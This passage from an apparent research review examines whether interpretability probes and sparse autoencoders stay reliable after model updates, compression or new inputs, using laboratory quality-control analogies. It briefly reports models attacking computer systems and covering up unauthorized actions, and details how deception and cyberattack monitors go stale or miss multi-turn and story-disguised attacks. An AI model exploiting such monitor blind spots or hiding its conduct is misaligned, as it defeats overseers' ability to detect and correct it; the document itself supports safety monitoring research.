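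A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read the activations directly. Lindsey also cites the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted, which its outputs may not reveal.

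These reasons concern what safety teams need now, and do not imply that full decomposition is impossible at scale. Cammarata, writing a few weeks earlier, thought its prospects were better than researchers had feared. But the shift affects which transfer results matter most. A monitor for unspoken reasoning can be a probe, and probes have worked well across architectures in the tests so far. Finding the cause of an incident requires an account of how the model's parts interacted, and there is much less evidence that the tools for producing one transfer.

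### How much does architecture matter?

*StefanHex's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2024) argues that researchers need not worry much if their methods work on only one architecture. Nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that speaks fluent English, or how even GPT-2 does it. The first such model should therefore be much harder to understand than the next. The argument is stronger if different architectures trained on the same data learn similar algorithms. A method that works on several architectures is then more likely to have found the algorithm than a quirk of one implementation.

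Those who hold the opposing view doubt that today's language models will lead to the most capable future systems. If a different design replaces them, methods closely tied to transformers may explain only the weaker systems. Similarly, testingthewaters suggests that the recent neuron findings may stop carrying over once fully recurrent architectures become the norm.

A possible reply is that society needs only one interpretable model at each level of capability, provided the case for using it is good enough. But a company that already has a better model with a different architecture would have commercial reasons not to give it up.

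The experiments support part of each position because convergence is a claim about what models learn, while the worry about new designs is about methods. Mamba and transformers have similar induction circuits, and the same probe recipes work on both, which supports convergence. But a method can fail even on a model that has learned a familiar algorithm. Mamba's shared input and output matrix made the logit lens misleading, and massive activations distorted SAE scores within a single architecture. The known transformer circuit gave researchers a good idea of what to look for in Mamba, but they still had to discover that the information was one position further on.

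## How do tools drift when models and inputs change?

A tool that works on a new model may later stop working because both the model and its use change. Companies fine-tune models after release and compress them to make them cheaper to run, and users write in other languages or paste in entire code repositories. Laboratories have a similar problem when lamps and detectors age, and they deal with it by repeatedly measuring the same object.

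### Check standards and control charts

Metrologists call this object a check standard. It has to be stable and similar to the items that the laboratory ordinarily measures. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the usual procedure in its *Standard Operating Procedure for Control Charts of Check Standards* (2019). The laboratory first measures the check standard on at least twelve different days. From the results it calculates a mean x̄ and a standard deviation s, then draws a control chart with two pairs of limits:

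warning limits: x̄ ± 2s

action limits: x̄ ± 3s

After that, the laboratory measures the check standard whenever it does calibrations, or on a fixed schedule if it does many, and plots each result. If nothing has changed, about 95 per cent of the results should fall within the warning limits and almost none should fall outside the action limits. If a result falls between the warning and action limits, the laboratory repeats the measurement. If the repeat also falls outside the warning limits, or if any result falls outside the action limits, the laboratory accepts no more calibration data until it has investigated and brought the process back under control.

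Small shifts can stay inside the limits for a long time. NIST's *How are bias and variability controlled?* says that this kind of chart is slow to detect shifts of half to one standard deviation. The alternative is to plot a moving average that gives recent results more weight:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the latest result and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A run of slightly high results pushes z steadily upwards, even if no single result would cause concern.

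A check standard also helps to tell whether the instrument or the samples have changed. Suppose a mill's protein readings rise by one point in August. If the reading for the check standard is the same as in July, the wheat has probably changed. If that reading is also one point higher, the cause is probably in the measurement, though not necessarily in the spectrometer. NIST's list of possible causes for a lasting shift includes damage to the check standard, damage to the laboratory's calibration reference, and a change of procedure.

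### A probe score of 0.24

For a probe, the natural check standard is a fixed set of prompts. Suppose a developer runs a deception probe on such a set many times, with the model writing fresh answers each time. The mean score is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.01, so the action limits are 0.17 and 0.23. After a model update, the mean score is 0.24.

This is four standard errors above the old mean. If the scores vary normally, chance alone would produce a result this far from the mean about once in 16,000 runs, so something has almost certainly changed. But the result does not show that the probe has drifted. The updated model may deceive more often on these prompts, in which case the probe is working. The update may instead have moved the model's activations, so that the probe's old weights give higher scores for the same behaviour. Someone may also have changed the system prompt or the software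 that runs the model, which is worth checking.

Any change in a French probe's score on fixed texts would be an error, but a deception probe's score may change because the updated model behaves differently on the same prompts, so the old labels may no longer be right. The developer needs fresh evidence of how the updated model behaves on the check prompts, whether the score rises or falls. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that, as representations drift, a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists.

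The mean can also stay the same when the probe has failed. Suppose half the answers are honest and score 0.05, while the other half are deceptive and score 0.35. If every answer scores 0.20 after the update, the mean has not moved, but the probe no longer separates honest answers from deceptive ones. The developer should therefore chart honest and deceptive cases separately. Conversely, if every score rises by 0.04, the probe ranks the answers as well as before, but more of them will cross a fixed alarm threshold.

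If the probe reads fixed texts instead of fresh answers, repeated runs on one model give almost identical scores. Limits based on the standard deviation of those scores will be so narrow that nearly any update will move the score outside them. The developer could instead base the limits on how far the score moved after earlier updates that turned out to be harmless.

### Probes after fine-tuning

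In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often model updates make a probe stale. Duan trained linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and retested them after twelve kinds of update. The fine-tuning updates used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices, called an adapter. Each test combined one model, one probe, one update, one layer and one random subsample of the training data.

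Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. LoRA caused large drops in 43 per cent of tests, and QLoRA, which fine-tunes a compressed model, caused them in 54 per cent. In 13.75 per cent of the tests after either kind of fine-tuning, the AUC fell below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable. Results differed greatly among the four probes. The figures below also include the compression updates, which did little damage.

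| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |

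Compression accounts for only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, the probe for personal information had a large drop in more than 80 per cent of tests, and the refusal probe in at most 12 per cent. The topic of the fine-tuning did not reliably predict which probes would fail. Fine-tuning on safety left the refusal probe fairly stable, while fine-tuning on privacy did the most damage to the probe for personal information.

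The table also shows that AUC can understate the harm. For high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the share of cases the probe caught fell by 11.7 percentage points. The drop at this rate matters because an alarm that runs on all of a company's traffic has to keep false alarms rare.

A stale probe still returns a score for every prompt, and nothing in the score shows that it is wrong. Duan found the drops by testing on labelled prompts. However, a model trained on details of the probe and the planned update could give some warning by predicting which probes were most at risk before anyone tested the updated model.

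Drift was much easier to repair than to detect. Probes retrained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but in a slightly different direction. Realigning the activations, which needs no labels, repaired all 111 stale cases in which Duan tried it. Realignment is the same idea as fitting a map between separately trained models, applied to two versions of one model.

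The 2,520 tests come from only four fine-tuning runs on each of two small models, and many reused the same adapter, so the exact percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent tests. Duan tested each LoRA adapter both separately from the model and merged into its weights, and almost exactly the same tests failed both times. The difference between 2 and 43 per cent is too large for the small number of runs to matter, but the difference between 43 and 54 per cent might not hold for other adapters.

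Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, saw the same pattern. Fine-tuning for refusal made ordinary probes stale, while compression alone mostly did not. They also built a probe that held up better. It describes each text by the angles between its activations u and those of several hundred fixed reference texts v:

angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

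After an update, the developer runs the reference texts through the model again. If the update has only rotated all the activations, the angles are unchanged and the old probe still works. The method slightly reduced accuracy when there was no update, with an AUROC of 0.949 instead of 0.965 on one safety dataset and 0.875 instead of 0.886 on another.

Longer training can stretch the activations as well as rotate them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps. Correcting for rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required a map that also stretched some directions more than others, which would change the angles between them. A developer who wants to monitor a model during training will therefore have to recalibrate repeatedly.

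### Sparse autoencoders after chat training

An SAE takes far more compute to train than a probe, so developers have a stronger reason to reuse one. Companies first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it into a chat model. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In the table, the native SAE was trained on the chat model and the carried SAE on the base model. The figures exclude massive activations.

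| Prediction loss of the chat model | Without an SAE | Native SAE | Carried SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 |
| Gemma v1 2B | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 |

On the chat model, the base-model SAE was almost as good as the chat-model SAE for Mistral and better for Qwen, but it severely degraded Gemma v1's predictions. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to chat training, which had changed Gemma v1's weights by an unusually large amount. Gemma 2 9B did not have this problem. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on its base version raised the chat version's loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version did.

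The excluded activations made up less than 1 per cent of the total, mostly at the start-of-text marker and at line breaks. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the carried-over Mistral SAE explained 32 per cent of the variance, down from 61 per cent. Training it further on 5 million tokens from the chat model raised this to 65 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the native SAE, which was trained on 800 million tokens.

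Unlike a probe, an SAE gives some warning when it fails, because a developer can compare its output with the activations it should reproduce, without needing labels. In Gemma v1, the SAE carried over from the base model activated 219 features per token in the chat model, compared with 39 in the base model, so counting active features would also have exposed the failure.

But good average reconstruction can hide errors in the directions that matter for safety. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base SAEs for Gemma with versions trained further on chat data. The two had similar prediction losses, yet the base SAE's reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original (about 31 degrees off), compared with 0.98 (about 11 degrees off) after the extra training.

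The features may also change meaning. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models and measured the effects of new text and a new model separately. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5 per cent, more than the further 2 to 3 per cent added by switching from the base model to the fine-tuned chat model. Both increases were very small for the Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

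The base and chat models shared only 10 to 50 per cent of their active features on the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens where their activations differed most. In Gemma 2 2B, only five of the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the base model were also in the chat model's top 64. Removing a direction built from the chat model's top 64 almost eliminated safe responses to harmful requests, as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing a direction built from the base model's top 64 had much less effect.

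Part of this difference may come from where the activations were measured. A base model has no chat format, so Galichin and colleagues read its activations at a line break after the request, whereas in the chat model they used the last token of the chat template. Still, they ran the test of removing directions entirely in the chat model, and it shows that someone who chose refusal features by studying the base model would have chosen badly. The SAE's low reconstruction error would not have revealed this. A developer can often reuse the dictionary after chat training but should recheck which inputs activate each important feature.

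Frontier developers reuse SAEs in this way. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base model of GPT-4o and applied it to chat conversations with fine-tuned versions.

### Adding images to a language model

Turning a language model into a LLaVA model is a larger change. Developers join the language model to an image encoder and fine-tune it to answer questions about pictures. In an Alignment Forum post, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues applied SAEs trained on text in Gemma v1 2B to a LLaVA model built on Gemma 2B. They showed the model small photographs from 100 categories and looked up the existing labels of the features that fired.

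In the first layer, the labels made no sense. The most common feature for dolphin pictures was labeled as being about cooking recipes and server deployment. By the tenth layer, a feature for underwater animals and marine research fired on 88 of 100 dolphin pictures. Results for cloud pictures were mixed even in a later layer, where 92 of 100 activated a feature for divine creation and celestial glory, and 89 activated one for cloud computing.

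A simple classifier that used the SAE features came close to the F1 score of LLaVA's own image encoder, 0.85. (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of detections that are correct.) A linear probe scored only 0.48, but the comparison is unfair because the probe used a single token at the end of the image, while the classifier pooled features from all 576 image tokens.

The high score shows that the features still carry information about the picture, but their labels could still be wrong, since a classifier can use the feature labelled "cloud computing" to recognise clouds. The size of the loss is unknown because Chen, Gallifant and colleagues did not train an SAE on LLaVA for comparison. The only warning was the mismatch between labels and pictures, which a person can see but an automatic monitor would miss.

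### Compression

Companies compress models mainly by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, or by pruning, which sets many weights to zero. Quantization barely affected Duan's probes. Across five methods, AUC dropped substantially in 1.9 per cent of 840 tests, and no probe became unusable.

For SAEs, the main evidence concerns pruning. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) set half of the weights in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B to zero. They chose which weights to remove by multiplying each weight's size by the typical size of its input. They compared SAEs from the original model with SAEs trained from scratch on the pruned one. The table gives the share of variance explained in layer 12 of the pruned Gemma model.

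| Part of the model | Original SAE | Original SAE, a quarter of its weights removed | Original SAE, half of its weights removed | SAE trained on the pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.793 | 0.727 | 0.859 |
| MLP output | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.539 | 0.750 |
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.828 | 0.883 |

In the residual stream, where most SAEs for monitoring operate, the original SAE was only 0.016 behind the native one. The gap was 0.12 for the MLP output. Gupte and colleagues recommend pruning the SAE as well, but the table shows that this only makes the SAE smaller, with little loss in performance as long as no more than about a quarter of the weights are removed.

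The original SAE did better than the native one on some tests. One test changes a single fact about a city, such as its country, and checks that the other facts stay the same. On the MLP output, the original SAE scored 0.55 for country and the native SAE scored 0.19. The gap may be due more to how the native SAE was trained than to pruning.

These results call for caution for two reasons. The scores measure how far the original SAE falls short of a native one, not how much it lost when the model was pruned, because the comparison omits its score on the unpruned model. The MLP results also seem to contain an error. The pruned model's loss without any SAE should be the same in every column, but Gupte and colleagues give 5.056 in one and 3.125 in the others. The residual-stream results do not have this problem.

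A developer can measure an SAE's reconstruction without labels, as they can after chat training. But Duan cites earlier work in which compression damaged the features even though the model's predictions stayed about as good, so an unchanged prediction loss is not enough to show that an SAE still works.

### New languages and new kinds of question

A tool can also fail when the model stays the same but its inputs change. A metrologist would call this a new kind of sample rather than drift.

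Serbian is an unusually clean test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both scripts to test SAE features in Gemma 3 27B. A language model had labeled each feature from the examples that activated it most. Karne kept features whose labels described content and that fired on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, then counted how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

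| Features that failed to fire | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| Layer 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, did not fire on a Cyrillic sentence about a visually impaired skier. Karne points out that choosing features by their response to English and Russian exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian. This selection method does not affect the comparison between Serbian's two alphabets. In layer 53, the features failed 1.35 times as often on Cyrillic as on Latin text. A related feature may have fired instead, so the model had not necessarily lost the meaning.

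The labels did not indicate any of this. Karne suggests writing them from examples in several languages, but has not tested the idea. It would make the labels more accurate but would not make the features fire, so anyone using a feature as an alarm would still need additional features for Serbian.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, kept the language the same and changed the kind of question. They looked inside Gemma 2 for signs that it recognises whether it can answer a question from the information given. On the training dataset, which pairs passages with questions, a linear probe was about 90 per cent accurate and the best single SAE feature about 80 per cent.

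Rewording the instructions around the passage in five ways made no real difference to how well the SAE features and the probe worked, but new kinds of question did. Both worked well on equations with a missing variable, but the SAE features did badly on yes-or-no questions and the probe did badly on questions about celebrities. Probes trained on different random samples of the same data also varied widely in accuracy on the new datasets, so good accuracy on familiar questions didn't show whether a probe would work on new ones.

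When Heindrich and colleagues used labels from each new dataset to choose a feature, they found one that was more than 80 per cent accurate every time. Combining up to five features chosen on the original dataset did not improve performance on the new ones, so restoring it required labelled examples of the new kind of question.

### Long prompts in a production system

The clearest evidence from a frontier developer concerns prompt length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash, then one of Google's main models. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts. They then hid attack requests in prompts filled with code, most of them close to a million tokens long.

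| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximum scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

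A simple average fails because the surrounding text dilutes the attack's high scores. Suppose an attack request has 200 tokens that each score 4, and ordinary code scores −1 per token. The request averages 4 on its own, but with 900,000 tokens of code around it, the average is (800 − 900,000) / 900,200, or about −0.999, almost the same as for code alone. Taking the maximum avoids this, but a harmless prompt of a million tokens has many chances to produce one high score, and the last probe in the table raised an alarm on most such prompts.

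Training on long prompts solved the problem at 22 times the cost. Averaging over short windows worked nearly as well and needed only short prompts for training. These results informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in Gemini.

Counting alarms alone would not have revealed the failure. The first two probes raised hardly any false alarms on long prompts, so they would have seemed to work well on traffic with few attacks. A check set of short prompts would not have revealed the failure either, which is why a check standard has to resemble the laboratory's ordinary work.

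Other changes in the input remain a problem. The ten-token-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests, missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42 per cent of those disguised as stories by another model. Sending uncertain cases to a full language model reduced the overall error, but the researchers do not claim that the system is robust against determined attackers.

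### Which changes are harmless?

Quantization has caused the fewest problems, at least for linear probes in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Merging an adapter into a model's weights made no more difference than running it separately, and rewording the instructions did not affect the answerability tools. The evidence on quantization and merging comes mostly from AUC, which measures only ranking, so a developer should still check a fixed alarm threshold after either change. Moving an SAE from a base model to its chat version usually worsens reconstruction only slightly, but that does not show that the old feature labels are still accurate.

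Gupte and colleagues left SAEs on quantized models to future work, and Duan did not test probes on pruned models. It is also unclear how far the fine-tuning results apply to frontier models, because a LoRA adapter is a small change compared with the months of training that can separate two releases of a commercial model. Kramár and colleagues studied new inputs to one version of Gemini, not the change from one version to the next. These experiments tested mainly probes and SAEs, so they do not show whether steering vectors or circuits found before an update remain valid after it.

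Most of the experiments also changed one thing at a time. Galichin and colleagues changed the text and the model in turn and found that the losses added up, but they measured only average reconstruction. A company may fine-tune a model, quantize it and release it in a new country in the same month. Nobody has measured how well a probe trained on short English prompts would detect an attack in a long Serbian one after those changes.

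## What can serve as a reference when the true answer is unknown?

A laboratory can check a spectrometer's reading of the water in butter by drying the butter in an oven. Researchers have no equivalent way to find the true mechanism behind a language model's answer, so they use substitutes. They test interpretability tools on untrained networks, on networks with a deliberately planted mechanism, against one another, and on practical tasks. Medical laboratories also rely on substitutes, and have found that a reference can mislead even when its value is correct.

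### Reference samples that behave unlike real ones

A certified reference material is a stable sample whose certificate gives the value of some property, the uncertainty of that value and its traceability. In medicine, the obvious material is patients' blood. Because laboratories need a lot of it and it spoils, producers pool, spike, stabilise or freeze-dry it. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* notes that this processing can change the structure of proteins and additives can interfere with the test.

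*Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process* defines a commutable material as one that behaves like a patient sample when different methods or laboratories test it. Suppose two methods both give correct results for every patient. On a processed control with a true value of 100, method A reads 100, but a preservative makes method B read 80. A laboratory that uses the control to correct method B will multiply its results by 1.25, making every patient's result from that method 25 per cent too high.

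A control sample can also give the expected result while patients' results are wrong. In November 2017, staff at a laboratory in China noticed that several patients' results for creatinine, a waste product used to assess the kidneys, didn't match their symptoms or earlier results, even though the control samples had passed. According to *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift*, someone had accidentally switched to a new batch of reagents without checking it, and one of the two reagents skewed the patients' results.

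The size of the problem depends on the substance and on the methods being compared. For troponin I, a protein measured to detect heart damage, *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* found that only pooled human serum was commutable among the major tests. The other materials had biases from −83 to 944 per cent. For sodium, *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* found that the bias differed by less than 1.5 per cent between processed and unprocessed serum. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* describes virus materials that are commutable between some pairs of methods but not others. When a control is unreliable, *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* advises testing new reagents on fresh patient samples.

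Laboratories can check commutability without knowing any patient's true value. They measure many patient samples by two methods, plot one set of results against the other, and see whether the control falls on the line formed by the patient samples.

In interpretability, the control is a network with known contents, the methods are interpretability tools, and the patient samples are ordinary trained models. The control network is commutable if tools rank in the same order on it as on ordinary models. Testing this requires a way to rank tools on ordinary models, such as by how well the tools predict the effects of interventions.

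### Untrained networks as blanks

Chemists also run blanks, which are samples without the substance they are testing for. If the test still detects it, the signal has another source. The equivalent in interpretability is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Randomising the weights exposed faulty saliency maps in 2018, and researchers have since found similar problems with probes, SAEs and tests of algorithms.

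*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper proposes running the whole interpretability procedure on B randomised networks as well as on the real one, then calculating

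p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small set can reach the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on random networks only in the middle layers.

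The third probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only their later layers were random. The probe explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location from the embeddings alone, and still explained about 38 per cent after the last random layer. It did clearly better on the final layers of the trained network, but most of the information it used was already in the embeddings.

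These results make sense because a random network transforms its input without erasing the differences between words. A review that contains "awful" still produces different activations from one that contains "wonderful". This is a serious objection to the claim that the network has learned to work out sentiment, but not to using a probe as an alarm, which only has to separate the two reviews.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described a sample of 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens the features fired on. In many settings, these judgements scored about as high for the randomised models as for the trained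 ones.

The score does measure something, because it fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced every token with fresh random numbers each time it appeared. But a feature can score well just by responding to one word. In an untrained model, one feature fired on "trainers" whether the word meant people, running shoes or medical simulators.

A different measure did separate the models. Let pₜ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, and calculate the entropy

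H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of zero. The average entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but generally stayed low in random models.

The gap in description scores between trained and random transformers also depended on model size. Earlier work had found that the scores separated the two in one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues found that random models scored relatively low when small, but that the gap narrowed in larger models. A researcher who had checked the score only on a small model would have trusted it too much on a large one.

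### Flexible maps can find any algorithm

Some researchers go beyond claiming that a network contains a feature and claim that it carries out a particular algorithm, such as checking whether two pairs of items match and then comparing the answers. To test this, they patch the activations thought to hold an intermediate answer from one run into another, and check whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs match.

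The intermediate answer may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform the activations with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. With activations h and h′ from the two runs, the altered activations are

φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h), φ(h′)))

where "swap" replaces chosen coordinates of the first with those of the second.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map φ can be any invertible function, it can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations therefore identify the input, and a sufficiently flexible map can perform the algorithm's computation itself.

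Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a small network with random weights. They then tested Pythia models on continuing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect before training began and at every stage afterwards, although the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. The scores came from held-out examples, so the maps had not just memorised their training data.

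Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the problem here but would miss anything the network represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be. Testing a map on an untrained network at least shows when it is too flexible. Mechanistic Validity, a website that applies measurement theory to interpretability, recommends reporting every such score alongside the scores for random directions and the untrained model. In its invented example, an accuracy of 0.48 looks less respectable beside 0.38 for random directions and 0.33 for the untrained model.

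### What a blank leaves out

We can use blanks to rank tools by how often they raise false alarms, but not by how much they miss, because a tool that never finds anything passes every time.

The result also depends on how the researcher makes the blank. Heap and colleagues compared untrained models with models whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same typical size. On several measures, the models with replaced weights looked more like the trained model. Random networks may also lack the massive activations that inflate SAE scores in many trained models, which would make the two sets of reconstruction scores incomparable. The best blank keeps everything except what the claim is about. For a claim about what a model computes beyond its embeddings, that means keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest.

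Researchers can also randomise the tool. Running a random sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a trained model shows how much the SAE's training adds, whereas randomising the language model and keeping the trained SAE shows how much the model's training adds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features did as well as trained SAEs on description scores, sparse probing and causal editing.

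### Planted mechanisms

Researchers can tell what a tool misses only if they already know something that the network contains. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which circuit a tool should find. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers, each trained to follow a chosen program so that swapping an intermediate value changes the output as it would in the program. The training also discourages components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output.

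Neither Tracr's networks nor InterpBench's are obviously commutable. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own coordinates, so a tool that reads single coordinates will look better than it would on a model that mixes them. InterpBench's weights are more natural because they come from training, but that training pushes the mechanism into components chosen in advance, which ordinary training does not do. Before using either kind of network to choose a tool for a frontier model, a developer would need evidence that tools rank the same way on ordinary models.

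Another option is to train an ordinary language model to have a hidden behaviour, as with the models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The network is realistic, but researchers know only the trigger and the behaviour, not how the network gets from one to the other. They can check whether a probe detects the trigger, but not whether a proposed circuit is correct. A behaviour added by brief, narrow training may also leave a simpler trace than one that develops on its own, so the near-perfect detection of the year trigger is weak evidence that a probe would detect deception that nobody had trained into the model.

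Even complete knowledge of a network may not give a single right answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* constructs a network with an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes that copy it:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

The usual faithfulness test switches off everything outside the circuit. The circuit containing only A passes, as do the circuit containing only B and the circuit containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

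Setting the input to 0 and forcing A to 1 does help, because the real network then outputs 1 while the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. Anyone who builds a reference network therefore has to state for which interventions a correct circuit must predict the network's output. Otherwise a benchmark might mark a tool wrong for finding B when the answer key lists A.

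### Testing the benchmarks

Chanin used planted features to test the benchmarks by which researchers judge SAEs. SAEBench, the standard collection, includes several of these:

- Sparse probing tests whether a few SAE features are enough to identify a property such as a person's profession.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It then deletes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away.
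- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features that matter most to the probe for one class, and measures how much more that probe suffers than the probes for related classes.

Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE from Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. If two SAEs are each tested once, their scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five scores before the difference is reliable at the 95 per cent level.

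He then used a synthetic model, which produces activations by adding up a few directions at a time from a known set of 16,384. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations. To measure an SAE's true quality, he matched its directions one-to-one with the known ones and averaged the cosine similarities. A good benchmark should rank the SAEs roughly in order of true quality.

| Benchmark | Variation between runs | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true quality |
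|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 1.2% | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.5% | 0.016 | not testable |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 4.4% | 0.031 | +0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 6.2% | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 features | 2.8% | 0.039 | +0.60 |

The first two columns of figures come from Gemma and the last from the synthetic model. Automated descriptions have no entry in the last column because the synthetic features do not correspond to anything in language.

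Spurious correlation removal with 500 features tended to give better SAEs lower scores. With ten features, the usual setting, it did better overall but still ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The +0.60 correlation for targeted probe perturbation is also misleading. Chanin included a control group of features that the SAEs were too small to track. A sound benchmark should show no correlation for that group, but targeted probe perturbation showed +0.71. With ten features, its correlation on the main group was −0.03.

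There is some evidence that the synthetic model is commutable for these benchmarks. On Gemma, scores for both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation with 500 features fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse. The most reliable benchmark on Gemma was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and sparse probing also tracked true quality best on the synthetic model.

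However, the result depends on how the synthetic model is built. When Chanin varied the model, the correlation between the spurious correlation removal score and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though part of that range may be noise because he tested each variant only once. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes another synthetic experiment in which one SAE design recovered 98.4 per cent of the planted features when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4 per cent when it could use 50. In synthetic models of this kind, activations are also constructed as sums of a few directions, which is the structure SAEs are designed to find. Tests on these models can therefore show that an SAE fails under favourable conditions, but not that real activations have this structure.

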